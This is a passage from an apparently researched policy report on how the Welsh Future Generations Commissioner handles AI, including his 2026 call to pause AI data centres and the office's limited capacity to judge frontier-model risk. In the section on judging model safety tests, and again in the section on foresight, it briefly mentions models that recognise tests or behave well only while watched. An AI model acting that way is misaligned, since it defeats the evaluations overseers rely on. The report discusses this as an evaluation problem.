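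After the government changed in May 2026, Walker asked the new ministers for an updated response to all his recommendations by 1 November. Plaid Cymru's concern in Westminster about superintelligence might have made the party more open to a commission, though recommendation 33 as written would not have required a commission to consider the subject.

### Why food came first

Walker's office has acknowledged that it worked harder on food than on AI. At the committee's session on 9 February 2026, the Liberal Democrat member Jane Dodds asked what the office had done about AI. Heledd Morgan, Walker's director of implementation and impact, who led the work, replied that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because the office could take on only so much. She said there had been "real energy and willingness in the system" to work on food. Plenty of others were already active on AI, she said, so the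 office had concentrated on bringing together people who might not otherwise have met.

Morgan also told Dodds that the government had met the office's recommendation on AI. She told the Senedd committee that the office had asked for "a specific resource" in the Welsh Government to look at AI, and that the government had since created an Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was about to absorb the Centre for Digital Public Services. If she meant recommendation 33, her account was generous, because Walker had asked for a commission to examine the effects of AI and set a direction, while the government had created a unit of civil servants to help it use AI. A month later, ministers said they did not need a commission because they had their advisory group, and did not mention the unit.

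In the rest of her answer, Morgan said the office had a seat on a strategic AI leadership group and was trying to influence the guidance that the Office for AI would publish. Walker had helped with an online course on AI for public servants, built around the Act. Morgan wanted decisions on AI to balance the opportunities for prosperity against the risks, with attention to "our global responsibility and our environmental impact". Global responsibility could include the effect of dangerous models on people in other countries, but she mentioned it together with the environment and gave no example unrelated to it.

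This advisory work may have been more useful than a published warning. Thousands of Welsh public servants will use AI tools, and a course that makes them think about fairness and long-term consequences can influence decisions that no commissioner could review one by one. The work also fits the office's preference for persuasion. But outsiders have little to judge it by, and they can't easily tell whether the guidance changed because Walker's staff were involved.

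The office's annual reports also gave food more prominence than AI, though the gap narrowed in 2026. The contents list of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) includes a chapter called "A Focus on Food" but none on AI, although both were areas of focus in the strategy. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), published in July 2026, labels both subjects a "critical focus" and gives each a chapter, with five pages for "Food & the Future" and three for "AI & the Future".

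The office still left AI out of some of its shorter texts. The annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks people for clean air and good lives. Walker's foreword then lists today's problems as rising costs, division, strained public services, nature loss and climate damage. *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*, his online summary of the report, describes progress on rivers, culture, repair and school vegetables but doesn't mention AI. The July briefing on the Act for new ministers proposes a new national indicator on food and diets but none on technology. Even on the web page where the office called for a pause on AI data centres that November, the site's menu listed food, but not AI, as an area of focus under Cymru Can.

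A website menu is weak evidence by itself, and an office that promises to concentrate on a few subjects has to neglect others. Food was also a defensible choice, and its results were easier to count than those of a comparable effort on AI would have been. By July 2026, 15 councils had accepted the need for a local food resilience plan, and the number taking part in a scheme to supply schools with Welsh vegetables had risen from six to 18.

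### The missing risk

The office's main statements on AI do not mention catastrophic risk. Neither Finding 7 nor recommendation 33 mentions AI safety, the misuse of a model to build a weapon or carry out an attack, or the possibility of people losing control of AI. Nobody at the February 2026 session, including the committee members, raised any of these, and the July briefing on the Act does not mention them. When a member asked Walker for his three messages to the next First Minister, he chose leading on the Act from the front, closing the gap between ambition and delivery, and giving more attention to involvement and prevention.

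Walker left out frontier AI, but probably not because he thought the Act forbade him to discuss it. Earlier in the session, while describing how the office raises money, he said that "everything is in scope of the well-being of future generations Act", though he was making a point about income rather than offering a legal opinion.

Morgan said that the office had limited capacity and that others were already working on AI. This explains some of the office's silence, though it explains silence about everyday uses of AI better than silence about catastrophic risk. The Welsh groups she named worked on guidance, training and adoption, so an office that joined them would end up talking about those subjects. The people working on loss of control were elsewhere, many of them at the AI Security Institute, which Morgan didn't list among the office's partners.

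The commissioner's office made prevention a central theme of its 2025 report, but it has not asked Welsh public bodies how they would cope if AI caused a serious disruption. The commissioner was arguably right to leave frontier AI models to London, because the institute has specialists and access to unreleased models, and a Welsh official repeating its warnings would add little. But that reasoning does not apply to asking Welsh public bodies how prepared they are.

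The office has already asked this sort of question about climate change. Recommendation 14 of the 2025 report called on every Public Services Board to assess the climate risks to its communities by the end of 2027 and to update the findings every five years. Only half of the boards had been doing such assessments. By July 2026, all 13 were working on one, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The boards had to find out which roads would flood and which residents would need help, not how to prevent climate change. A similar request about AI could cover hospitals losing their computers, an attack on a water company, or an epidemic that began with the misuse of an AI model.

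The next opportunity is the Future Trends Report, which the Welsh Ministers must publish by May 2027. Walker's staff contribute to it through Hwb Dyfodol, a network they set up to teach public servants how to think about the future. The network had more than 90 members by the summer of 2026, and they already practise imagining unwelcome futures and working out what a public body should do about them now. Walker's staff could give them a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails or turns out to be dangerous, and pass the results to the officials writing the report. The local boards would then have the results in time for their own assessments, due the same year.

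## Why did the commissioner call for a pause on AI data centres in 2026?

On 20 November 2026, Derek Walker called for Wales to temporarily stop approving new AI data centres. His office had previously asked for a commission, better guidance and training on AI, none of which would have restricted companies. A pause would restrict them, and Walker linked it to the Act. His call is the most forceful use of the Act on an AI matter so far, although the underlying dispute was about land, electricity and water.

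### What companies want to build

Senedd Research reports that Wales had 154 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in 2024, more than any other part of Great Britain except London, which had 1,048 MW. The industry measures capacity by the most power a data centre can draw, because power limits how many computers it can run.

The two Welsh AI Growth Zones date from November 2025. The northern zone has sites on Anglesey and in Gwynedd, near Wylfa, where the UK's first small modular nuclear reactors are due to be built. The southern zone follows the M4 from Newport to Bridgend. The UK Government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone and has set aside £4.5 million for a team to advise councils on planning. The Welsh Government said in a written Senedd answer, *WQ98005* (2026), that the zones are meant to create significant AI computing capacity by 2030.

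Senedd Research's briefing gives figures for five large sites.

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Newport | 148 when complete | Open, not yet at full size |
| Vantage, Bridgend | about 592 | Plans accepted |
| Microsoft, Newport | about 200 | Planned |
| Curtis Hall, Llanrumney (Cardiff) | about 150 | Awaiting a decision |
| Prosperity Parc, Anglesey | 349 | Planned |
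| Total | about 1,439 | |

The Bridgend figure of 592 is an estimate, based on plans that describe a campus about four times the size of Vantage's Newport one (4 × 148). The total is rough because some of the other figures may cover the computers but not the cooling, but it is about nine times what Wales had in 2024.

If the Llanrumney site drew 150 MW all year, it would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity (150 MW × 8,760 hours). That is about three and a half times the 0.37 TWh that all the data centres in Wales and south-west England together used in 2024.

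Wales will need much more electricity anyway. The Welsh Government told the Senedd (2025) that it expected demand to rise by 300 per cent by 2050, to four times the present amount. In February 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026) had already warned the then economy secretary that renewable energy had not kept pace with the government's ambitions, and that capacity would have to quadruple by 2035 to meet existing targets. Since the main target is for renewables to match all the electricity Wales consumes, every large new consumer makes that target harder to meet.

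Water use is harder to total because it depends on the cooling system. Some systems evaporate water continuously, while others recirculate it but use more electricity. When a member of the Senedd asked in January 2026 how Wales was preparing for the extra demand, the government pointed to its Strategic AI Advisory Group and to talks with operators about cooling (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026). The group was an odd choice for advice on rivers and reservoirs because its members came mostly from business and the unions.

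### The car park in Llanrumney

In January 2026 Curtis Hall, a Northamptonshire developer, applied to build a data centre on the Cardiff East park and ride site in Llanrumney, and the application turned the issue into a national argument. *Air quality concerns raised over data centre plans* (Molloy, 2026) describes fears about what nearby residents would breathe. *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre's only supporter* (Gogarty, 2026) explains that gas turbines would power the site until it is connected to the national grid, which some politicians fear could take five years or longer.

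If the turbines supplied the full 150 MW all year, they would emit about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is more than 1 per cent of Wales's annual emissions. The site would probably fill up gradually, so emissions would be lower at first, but a council thinking about the long term would want to know how long the turbines might run.

The land also already provides 1,000 parking spaces for staff and patients travelling to the Heath hospital. Cardiff Council, which is the planning authority, wants to sell it to Curtis Hall. The law allows a council to be both seller and planning authority if it keeps the two roles separate, but objectors had reason to be suspicious.

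The scheme drew more than 3,000 objections, which campaigners believe is a Welsh record. The council listed two comments in support, but it seems to have misfiled one of them. Gogarty raises the possibility that a vocal online supporter was a fake persona made with AI. Jo Stevens, the Labour MP for Cardiff East and a former Welsh Secretary, backed the scheme and was thought to be the first elected politician to do so, according to *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre* (Shipton, 2026).

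Welsh ministers first stepped in at the beginning of September. They issued a holding direction, which prevents a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take the decision themselves (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). A few days later Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, turned down a Labour MP's request for a moratorium on data centres, saying he understood the concerns but "won't go as far as a moratorium" (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). His answer does not bind Wales, where planning is devolved.

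Cardiff's planning officers still recommended approval. Shipton (2026), in *Council accused of rushing controversial data centre plan*, reports that critics accused the council of rushing the most objected-to plan in its history to committee, and campaigners then argued that granting permission could be unlawful. Less than 24 hours before the committee was due to meet, ministers called the application in (Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Normally, an inspector now examines the case and reports to ministers, who decide.

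Once ministers had taken over the Llanrumney case, they were responsible for both the case and national policy. This changed the position under the Wales Act, because the commissioner works mainly on national policy and not on single applications.

### The call for a pause

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, wanted approvals of AI data centres to stop until national guidance and safeguards were in place, and decisions to be brought into line with the Act. He made his call nine days after campaigners had warned Cardiff that approval could be unlawful. Welsh planning policy does not mention data centres, so councils need not give any particular weight to the demand for them or the strain they cause.

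Before Walker spoke, Friends of the Earth's October petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, had already called for a moratorium until there was a plan explaining why Wales needs data centres and how many it can support while meeting its climate and nature targets. The petition cited concerns about electricity, water, heat and air pollution. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reports that after Walker spoke, CPRW, the Welsh countryside charity, backed a pause until the data centres' collective environmental impact had been assessed.

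The word "collective" is important in CPRW's version because no council is responsible for assessing whether Wales can cope with all five sites in the table. A council deciding one application can assess whether the local grid and river can cope with it, and can reasonably say that its own site is a small part of the problem. The Act's five ways of working suit this problem quite well, since they encourage councils to agree on one shared set of rules and to identify a shortage before construction begins.

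Several of the Act's goals also support a pause. The prosperity goal describes a society that uses resources "efficiently and proportionately", which gives a planner grounds to ask what the electricity is for. Turbine fumes and lost hospital parking fall under the health goal. The equality goal is relevant because Protect the Wild's *Tell the Senedd to say no to the Llanrumney datacentre* describes the ward as one of Cardiff's most deprived. But a minister who wanted the data centre could also cite the Act, because the prosperity goal favours innovation.

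The Well-being of Future Generations Act has more force over data centres than over most AI questions because of section 2 of the Planning (Wales) Act 2015. That section requires ministers and councils to decide planning applications as part of carrying out sustainable development under the Well-being Act, but it does not change the weight they give to any particular consideration. They must therefore have the Well-being Act's purpose in mind, but may still conclude that jobs matter more than water.

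The scope of the pause is less clear. The English headline on the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales website refers to "all AI data centres". The Welsh headline, on the page *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata*, specifies new AI developments, which is presumably what Walker meant. In Shipton's December report, Walker asks for a pause on all new data centres, with no mention of AI. The difference matters because the same building can store hospital records one year and run chatbots the next. Neither "data centre" nor "AI data centre" has a formal definition. Edinburgh's councillors had a similar problem with "green data centre", a term that nobody had clearly defined, according to Data Centre Review's *SNP backs calls for temporary ban on AI data centre developments*.

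The most practical way to impose a pause would probably be to order councils to refer applications to ministers. Ministers did this with fracking in February 2015, when they directed councils to send them any application they intended to approve. Telling councils not to decide applications would work less well, because developers can appeal if a decision takes too long, and the appeal goes to ministers anyway. Ministers would still have to consider each case on its merits, but they could give great weight to the lack of a national plan.

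Walker could not impose any of this, and his call does not create a duty to reply, as a section 20 recommendation would. The energy review he announced in July might have been a stronger option, because he could use it to formally recommend that ministers work out how much data centre energy demand Wales can meet.

### The case for building

Burnham argued that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment. The UK Government has treated them as critical infrastructure since 2024, with good reason, since hospitals, banks and most offices now depend on them. Wales has advantages as a site. It lies between the big clusters in London and Ireland, and it has a semiconductor industry in the south, wind and hydropower, and plans for nuclear power. A country worried about emissions might do better to host data centres near clean power than to let them be built beside a coal plant elsewhere.

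Adam Price, the energy minister, wants Wales to benefit from the data centres it hosts, but the evidence on jobs is not encouraging. The UK Government expects 3,400 jobs from the northern zone and at least 5,000 from the southern one, including temporary work in both cases. A data centre approved in 2024 at Tremorfa, also in Cardiff, was expected to create 1,000 jobs during construction and 200 afterwards. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a campaign group, found that most data centres permanently employ 20 to 50 people. Evidence from the United States is slightly more encouraging. Data centres there, especially the largest, do create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's supporters claim.

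The industry body techUK has a better argument, that the main economic value of data centres is in what they let other businesses do. This is surely true in general, but it is a weak reason to build one in Llanrumney. For most purposes, a Cardiff business such as a bakery can use a server in Slough just as well, while the fumes, noise and lost parking affect the area around the data centre.

The £10 billion investment figure also needs care, because much of the money would go on computers made abroad, and servers and network equipment typically last between three and eight years. The strongest argument for building is probably that Wales could lose the chance to do so later. A company it turns away may not come back when the guidance is ready, and by then someone else may have the grid connection that company would have used. Walker's pause would be easier to defend if it were short and he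 set a date for the guidance.

### Would a pause in Wales slow frontier AI?

People who fear catastrophe from frontier AI have often looked to computing power as a way to control it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the reasoning in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large collections of AI chips are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to them, their quantity is easy to measure, and very few companies can make them. Governments can therefore use computing power to see who is developing powerful models, influence who can do so, and enforce rules. Algorithms and data, by contrast, are easy to copy and hide.

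A sustainability law seems to offer a way to address AI risk, because AI chips are housed in data centres, which need land, electricity and perhaps water. Wales can refuse a data centre without having any power over AI itself, but there is a problem with the numbers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, forecast in late 2025 that five American sites would each reach about 1,000 MW during 2026. The sites belonged to, or served, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Llanrumney's 150 MW is 3 per cent of their combined total of about 5,000 MW. The five Welsh sites together come to 1,439 MW, or 29 per cent of that total.

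A pause on approvals could not affect all 1,439 MW, because Vantage already has its Newport campus and the Bridgend plans have been approved. Subtracting those leaves 699 MW (1,439 − 148 − 592), or less if any of the remaining projects already have permission. If all of that capacity had been meant for frontier development and none of it were built elsewhere, the loss would equal 14 per cent of the capacity of the five American sites.

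Neither assumption is realistic. Companies use data centres for ordinary cloud storage and for running finished models as well as for training new ones, and they can install chips in Texas if they cannot install them in Cardiff. If companies replaced nine-tenths of the blocked capacity, the net loss would be about 70 MW, or 1.4 per cent of the capacity of the five sites. Nine-tenths is a guess, but it would have to be far too high for a Welsh pause to noticeably affect frontier AI.

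Investment figures suggest that companies could build elsewhere if Wales paused new data centres. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly because of data centres, and Senedd Research cites an expected rise of 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. The £10 billion planned for South Wales over several years is roughly 2 per cent of the 2026 figure. Companies could also build in other parts of the UK. The UK Government expects its AI Growth Zones to make room for up to 4,000 MW in total, most of it outside Wales.

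In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated that training a leading model took 100 to 150 MW. The Llanrumney site in Wales would draw about that much, so it could have trained a frontier model by that year's standards. They also projected that the largest training runs would need more than 4,000 MW by 2030, when Llanrumney might still not have its grid connection. By then the site would be too small to train a frontier model alone, although it could run thousands of copies of one.

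The wait for grid connections also makes a pause less effective at slowing construction. New York has introduced a one-year pause, the first by a US state, but TechFinitive's *Is it time to stop building data centres?* points out that 12,000 MW of data centres were already queuing there for connections. Sorting out the queue could affect building times more than the pause does. The same may be true in Cardiff. If the grid connection is five years away, a developer who waits a year for guidance would lose a year of running on gas, but might lose nothing after that.

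Ireland gives some idea of what happens over a longer period. It restricted new data centres around Dublin from 2021 to 2025 because of strain on the grid. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent in 2025, because centres already built or approved kept filling up. The restriction may well have prevented something worse, but it did not shrink the sector.

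A better argument for the pause as a safety measure is that Wales is not the only country where one has been proposed. Scotland has 24 projects in planning, and the governing SNP has backed a temporary moratorium, which the Scottish Government is considering (IET's *Scotland mulls AI data centre ban as energy concerns grow*). Analysts at Morgan Stanley, quoted by TechFinitive, think that local opposition is putting pressure on costs and timelines, so enough small pauses might together cause a real delay. But the same analysts expect that opposition could change where companies build, and as long as data centres are welcome somewhere, the pauses may mainly move them elsewhere.

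Even a worldwide wave of such pauses would be a strange way to deal with dangerous models, because the conditions for ending them would not cover model safety. Walker's pause would end once Wales had its planning guidance and safeguards. A reckless developer with clean power could then go ahead before one that tested its models carefully but relied on dirty power.

A pause could also count against Wales under the goal of global responsibility if it moved building elsewhere. A data centre refused in Cardiff might end up on a grid that burns more coal, or in a country whose government has no interest in what the models can do. Llanrumney would benefit from cleaner air, but people elsewhere would face the rest of the problem.

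None of the three uses of computing power that Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe depends on stopping construction. The simplest is knowing who is using the computers. Planning permission does not normally reveal this, because it attaches to the land and the tenant can change. But companies in the Growth Zones are asking for public help, including faster access to electricity. In return, the UK and Welsh governments could ask each operator to tell the AI Security Institute about any customer using its site to train a model above a certain size. This would cost a storage company almost nothing, and the institute would learn more about frontier AI in Wales than it would from a pause.

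## Does the office have the staff and knowledge to judge frontier AI?

Derek Walker's call for a pause was about land, water and electricity, subjects his staff have dealt with for years. To call for measures on the models themselves, such as better testing before release, he would need people who could judge whether the existing tests are any good. His office is small, and it was already busy before data centres became a subject of national debate.

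### A small office with a wide remit

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales received about £1.68 million from the Welsh Government for running costs in 2024-25, and had 27 staff in March 2025. Some worked part time, so over the year the office had the equivalent of about 23 full-time employees, down from 27 the year before. Staff cost £1.54 million, out of net spending of £1.63 million. Unless the office found more money, it would have to replace an existing employee to hire an AI specialist.

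Walker had asked ministers for £1.89 million, and wrote that the smaller sum he received had held back his plans. The office had received £1.48 million in 2018-19 (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Over six years its funding rose by 13 per cent while consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so it could buy roughly a tenth less than in Sophie Howe's time. Ministers added small sums for particular purposes in 2024-25, including £15,000 for phones and laptops and £11,402 for a cultural exchange with Bradford, but nothing for AI.

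Besides Walker, the senior team has seven directors. Their fields are health; culture and external relations; implementation; people; climate, nature and planning; finance and IT; and the well-being economy. None has AI in their title. Walker's strategy puts AI under the economy mission, but the director of implementation, Heledd Morgan, led the work on it alongside her main job of helping public bodies to apply the Act. More junior staff also have wide portfolios. The commissioner's *Our team* page lists one policy lead for health, long-term thinking and prevention, and an earlier version listed another for climate, nature, economy and food.

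The office's staff serve 55 public bodies and pursue five missions. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that they gave expert advice 492 times in 2025-26, 9 per cent fewer than the 540 requests they answered the year before. But Walker told the Senedd committee in February 2026 that they had given 825 pieces of advice and support in nine months, so the two figures must count different things. He also said that his staff could not keep answering everyone individually, and that eight public bodies had joined in 2024 with no new money to support them. Staff would have to fit any work on frontier AI around these demands.

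### What a judgement on frontier AI takes

Developers usually publish a long document with each new frontier model, explaining how they tested it and why they think it is safe enough to release. A developer might report that the model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know whether the testers set the model quiz questions or watched people attempt laboratory tasks with and without it. A study with volunteers may have had too few to reveal a moderate effect, and testers who used questions may have stopped before finding the prompts that bring out what the model can do. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently.

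Alarming results can be just as hard to interpret. Jasper Götting and colleagues wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists correctly answered 22.1 per cent of questions chosen to suit their specialities. Someone who has worked in a laboratory would ask how far written advice can replace practical skill, whereas a generalist might conclude that anybody with o3 could outdo a virologist. Cyber security needs the same kind of specialist judgement, since a model that finds a flaw in one program may still be unable to get through a hospital's defences unnoticed.

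Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make such weapons, though it had not confirmed this. An adviser would have been wrong to report this to Walker as either proof of danger or an all-clear.

Published documents also leave out much, partly because details of a biological test could help an attacker. Judging a model competently therefore requires access to it before release, or to people who have had that access and can discuss what they found.

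The AI Security Institute, which has this access, employs more than 100 technical specialists. In 2023, the UK Government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in initial funding, about 60 times the annual budget of Walker's office.

### What foresight can supply

The office's closest in-house resource for judging frontier AI is Hwb Dyfodol ("future hub"), its foresight network for public servants. Petranka Malcheva, the policy lead for health and prevention, developed it. In 2024-25 it ran five workshops for 85 people from 35 organisations. It had 48 members that year, including staff from Cardiff Council, Public Health Wales and Natural Resources Wales, and its membership has since nearly doubled. Transport for Wales has used the training in planning its projects.

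In this kind of foresight, people typically collect early signs of change, identify the most important uncertainties, and build several contrasting futures around them. They then test a plan in each future, without having to forecast which one will happen. A health board might imagine a future in which AI agents do most of its administration and the supplier suddenly withdraws the model. It might discover that no one remembers how to run a waiting list without the agent, and decide to keep some staff in practice. The board could justify this precaution without knowing how likely that future was, because it would cost little and would also help in an ordinary computer failure.

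This makes foresight useful for a danger whose probability experts dispute. But participants can explore only the futures that somebody thinks of. Transport planners and public health staff will more readily imagine lost jobs and bad chatbots than a model that behaves well only while people are watching it. An AI safety researcher at the workshop could raise that possibility. The participants would still have to rely on somebody's tests to learn whether today's models behave that way.

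### Whom could the office ask?

The Act gives the commissioner an advisory panel, which met twice in 2024-25. Its members included the other Welsh commissioners, a trade unionist, a business representative and the chair of Natural Resources Wales. None held a seat because of their knowledge of AI. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales also has a seat, and Isabel Oliver, who took that job in early 2025, had been chief scientific officer at the UK Health Security Agency. She is well placed to judge how an engineered epidemic would affect Wales, though perhaps not whether an AI model could help someone start one. Ministers can also appoint panel members of their choosing. They have used this power to bring in charities, and could use it to add an AI safety expert without changing the Act.

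A more obvious source of advice is the Strategic AI Advisory Group, which ministers cited when they declined Walker's request for a commission. The Welsh Government's *Strategic AI Advisory Group meeting* (2026) records that Gina Neff chaired the 9 March session instead of a minister. Attendees included Tramshed Tech, whose Cardiff building houses the commissioner's office, and academics from Cardiff and Bangor, who had just joined the group.

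The commissioner's office does not appear in the notes, either as an attendee or among those who sent apologies. Morgan had said the office sat on a "strategic AI leadership group", but that may be a different body. If so, the office was helping to shape guidance for public servants while others advised ministers on strategy.

In March the advisory group discussed AI skills, the use of AI in public services, and digital ageism. Members wanted Wales to focus on a few high-impact uses and learn from them before expanding. The notes mention bias and responsible use, but not dangerous models, loss of control or the AI Security Institute. Some members may know a lot about these subjects, but ministers would not have learned about them from this meeting.

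The discussion of ageism is a useful precedent because the Older People's Commissioner for Wales prompted it. Her office published a report in October 2025 with recommendations on AI, which the group discussed before agreeing to consider how the rules for governing and buying AI could take better account of age. She knew enough about older people to show where AI systems might fail them, and did not need to understand how to train a model. Walker could write a similar paper on what the failure or misuse of a frontier model would mean for Welsh services. The group also agreed to explore short-term working groups for topics that needed more detailed input, and frontier risk is surely one of them.

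Welsh universities could supply part of the knowledge. Cardiff University has an established cyber security research group, and its scientists worked with Public Health Wales to sequence coronavirus samples during the pandemic. Both kinds of experience are relevant to the misuse of AI. No Welsh university is well known for work on loss of control, so Walker would probably have to look to London, Oxford or Cambridge for help with that.

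The Auditor General's staff are experts in judging whether public bodies plan properly. Audit Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* lists an April 2025 report on lessons from audits under the Act. In May 2025, the auditors found that the Welsh Government was giving too little thought to what its departments contributed to the aims of its infrastructure strategy. Neither project concerned frontier AI. These auditors could check whether a hospital had rehearsed a week without computers, but they would have no particular advantage over Walker's own staff in interpreting a model's safety tests.

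Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, can also pay for advice. Before writing to ministers about renewable energy in February 2026, he held a roundtable and hired the Institute of Welsh Affairs for its "expertise and objectivity". A briefing on frontier AI need not cost much, and his deputy can approve spending of up to £50,000. But while his staff know enough about energy to choose a good adviser and question a weak answer, they might not notice if a consultant hired to report on frontier AI wrote about chatbots instead.

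### How much does a guardian need to know?

There is a good case that a guardian of future generations should ask questions and commission advice, and leave the testing to others. Walker's office had no climate modellers when it asked every Public Services Board to assess its climate risks. It could ask ministers who in Cardiff reads the AI Security Institute's reports, and what they have changed as a result. It could ask health boards how many of their services depend on the same AI model. These questions are about Welsh public bodies, which the office understands better than the institute does, and a bad answer would be fairly easy to recognise.

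The comparison with climate change is imperfect, though. The UK Government must publish a climate risk assessment every five years, and a council can use it without deciding which climatologist is right. Governments also have a summary of the research on AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But specialists still differ enormously over how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a commissioner who wanted to say how much Wales should spend on preventing one would have to decide whom to believe.

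The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a layperson who can't assess the science can still look at how well each expert answers the others, what further experts think, and each one's qualifications, interests and track record. Some of this works for frontier AI. Looking at interests helps, because developers have a commercial interest in calling their models safe, and sometimes in making them sound powerful. Track records help less, because although forecasters can build one on how quickly models improve, nobody has one on AI catastrophes.

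Applying Goldman's tests to AI would take a well-informed generalist with good contacts, and the office could probably afford one. At the office's median salary of £43,190, plus employer's pension and national insurance contributions, the post would cost about £60,000 a year, less than 4 per cent of the office's funding in 2024-25. That salary would not attract many people who can test frontier models, but the job would be to read the results of such tests and know whom to ask about them. Walker could also ask the institute to lend him somebody for a few months. His office had no secondees in 2024-25.

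### Does the office act on what its staff already know?

A sceptic would reply that an office without such a person won't know which questions to ask, and will take up whatever AI concern its existing staff understand. The office's record gives this some support. Helen Nelson, the director for climate and nature, had previously led two environmental organisations, according to the *Our team* page on the office's old website. In its 2025-26 annual report, the office gave climate and nature seven pages and AI three. In July 2026 Walker chose energy as the subject of his first section 20 review. The AI restriction he eventually asked for was on data centres.

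But the sceptic's claim fits the earlier years less well. Until 2026 the office talked about AI mainly in connection with jobs, discrimination and digital skills, and mentioned carbon as one risk among several. If environmental staff had been steering its work on AI, data centres should have come first. A broader claim, that the office sticks to familiar subjects, fits the evidence better because the office has long worked on employment and equality too, but it is harder to disprove.

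The timing of the pause has another explanation. By November 2026, thousands of people had objected to the data centre in Llanrumney, and Welsh ministers had taken over the decision. An office staffed by computer scientists might well have spoken up about data centres that month, but it would probably also have asked about the models inside them.

Walker has also spoken on subjects well outside his staff's fields. In 2024-25 he urged the First Minister to call for a ceasefire in Gaza and an end to arms sales, although none of his directors covers foreign policy. The same year his office held a summit on seaweed farming, and its partners, the conservation charity WWF and the Earthshot Prize, supplied much of the knowledge. Whether the office speaks on a subject seems to depend less on its expertise than on whether someone outside brings it a problem in terms it recognises, as the objectors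 in Llanrumney did.

The office's 2024-25 report named partners including Public Health Wales, Natural Resources Wales, the national museum and Cardiff University, but none that specialises in AI safety. The AI Security Institute could start to change that by offering Walker's staff an afternoon's briefing, which would cost much less than a new post and might show whether he needs one.

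## Do other future-generations laws and offices reach AI risk any better?

Like Wales, Hungary and Malta have an official guardian for future generations. Israel had one for about five years, and politicians in London and Edinburgh have tried to pass laws modelled on the Wales Act. On paper, some of these laws and bills suit AI better than the Wales Act does. Israel's law listed technology among its subjects and let the guardian delay a parliamentary vote, and the London bill covered unlikely but severe disasters.

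### Land, water and native species

Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 to defend the right to a healthy environment. The first holder, Sándor Fülöp, could tell any person or company illegally damaging the environment to stop, and could ask a court to order them to. No guardian in Wales, Malta or Israel has had such a power over private companies. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, notes that Fülöp seldom used this power, partly because using it seemed to mean doing the environmental authorities' work.

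A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, ended the separate office in 2012. The guardian is now a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, Hungary's chief ombudsman, and can no longer take polluters to court. The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011 on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2011) defines "the interests of future generations" as the values in Article P of the Fundamental Law, which are natural resources ("in particular arable land, forests and the reserves of water"), biodiversity and cultural artefacts. The state and everyone else must preserve them.

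That wording covers the land and water that data centres use and, like the Welsh resilience goal, a crop disease designed with the help of a frontier model. It is a poor fit for loss of control, because Article P protects what future Hungarians will inherit, which presupposes that there will be future Hungarians. If an AI system killed everyone in Hungary, the country's forests and native species would probably thrive.

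But Hungarian judges have been willing to read the article broadly. In June 2025 the Hungarian Constitutional Court held that it covers the climate, although the text does not mention climate, and called on Parliament to legislate by 30 June 2026. Gyula Bándi, then Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, highlighted the court's reasoning in *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye* (2025). The judges argued that the state cannot preserve natural and cultural resources unless it also protects the climate they depend on. A lawyer could try the same argument on AI, but would have to show that AI endangers Hungary's natural or cultural resources, not only its people.

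The court has also adopted the precautionary principle, which the Wales Act lacks. The Fundamental Law left it out, although Fülöp had asked the drafters to include it. But in 2018 the judges relied on Article P, among other provisions, when they struck down a rule that would have let people drill wells and take groundwater without limit. Krajnyák credits that decision with making precaution a constitutional test. The President of the Republic brought the case, using arguments that Bándi had written. So Hungary's narrower text has had more effect in court than the Welsh one, which judges have mostly declined to enforce.

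The deputy still has some scope to address AI. He may warn the public of dangers to the rights of "a larger group of natural persons, the future generations in particular", and those rights need not concern nature. Bándi also reads the mandate as including the right to physical and mental health, which would cover an epidemic. If the deputy proposes an inquiry or a constitutional case, the chief ombudsman must pursue it or explain the refusal to Parliament. But the law requires the deputy to be a lawyer, and he would need someone else to assess whether an AI model was dangerous.

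Bándi's best-known interventions have been about land, water and climate. The chief ombudsman, Imre Juhász, spoke for Hungary when ombudsmen discussed AI at a summit in Baku in June 2026. Report's *Imre Juhász* (2026) quotes him on algorithms that reject job applicants and systems that watch employees minute by minute. He described AI as a daily reality rather than an abstract idea about the future, and the harms he cited do already occur.

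### Malta's broad law and local projects

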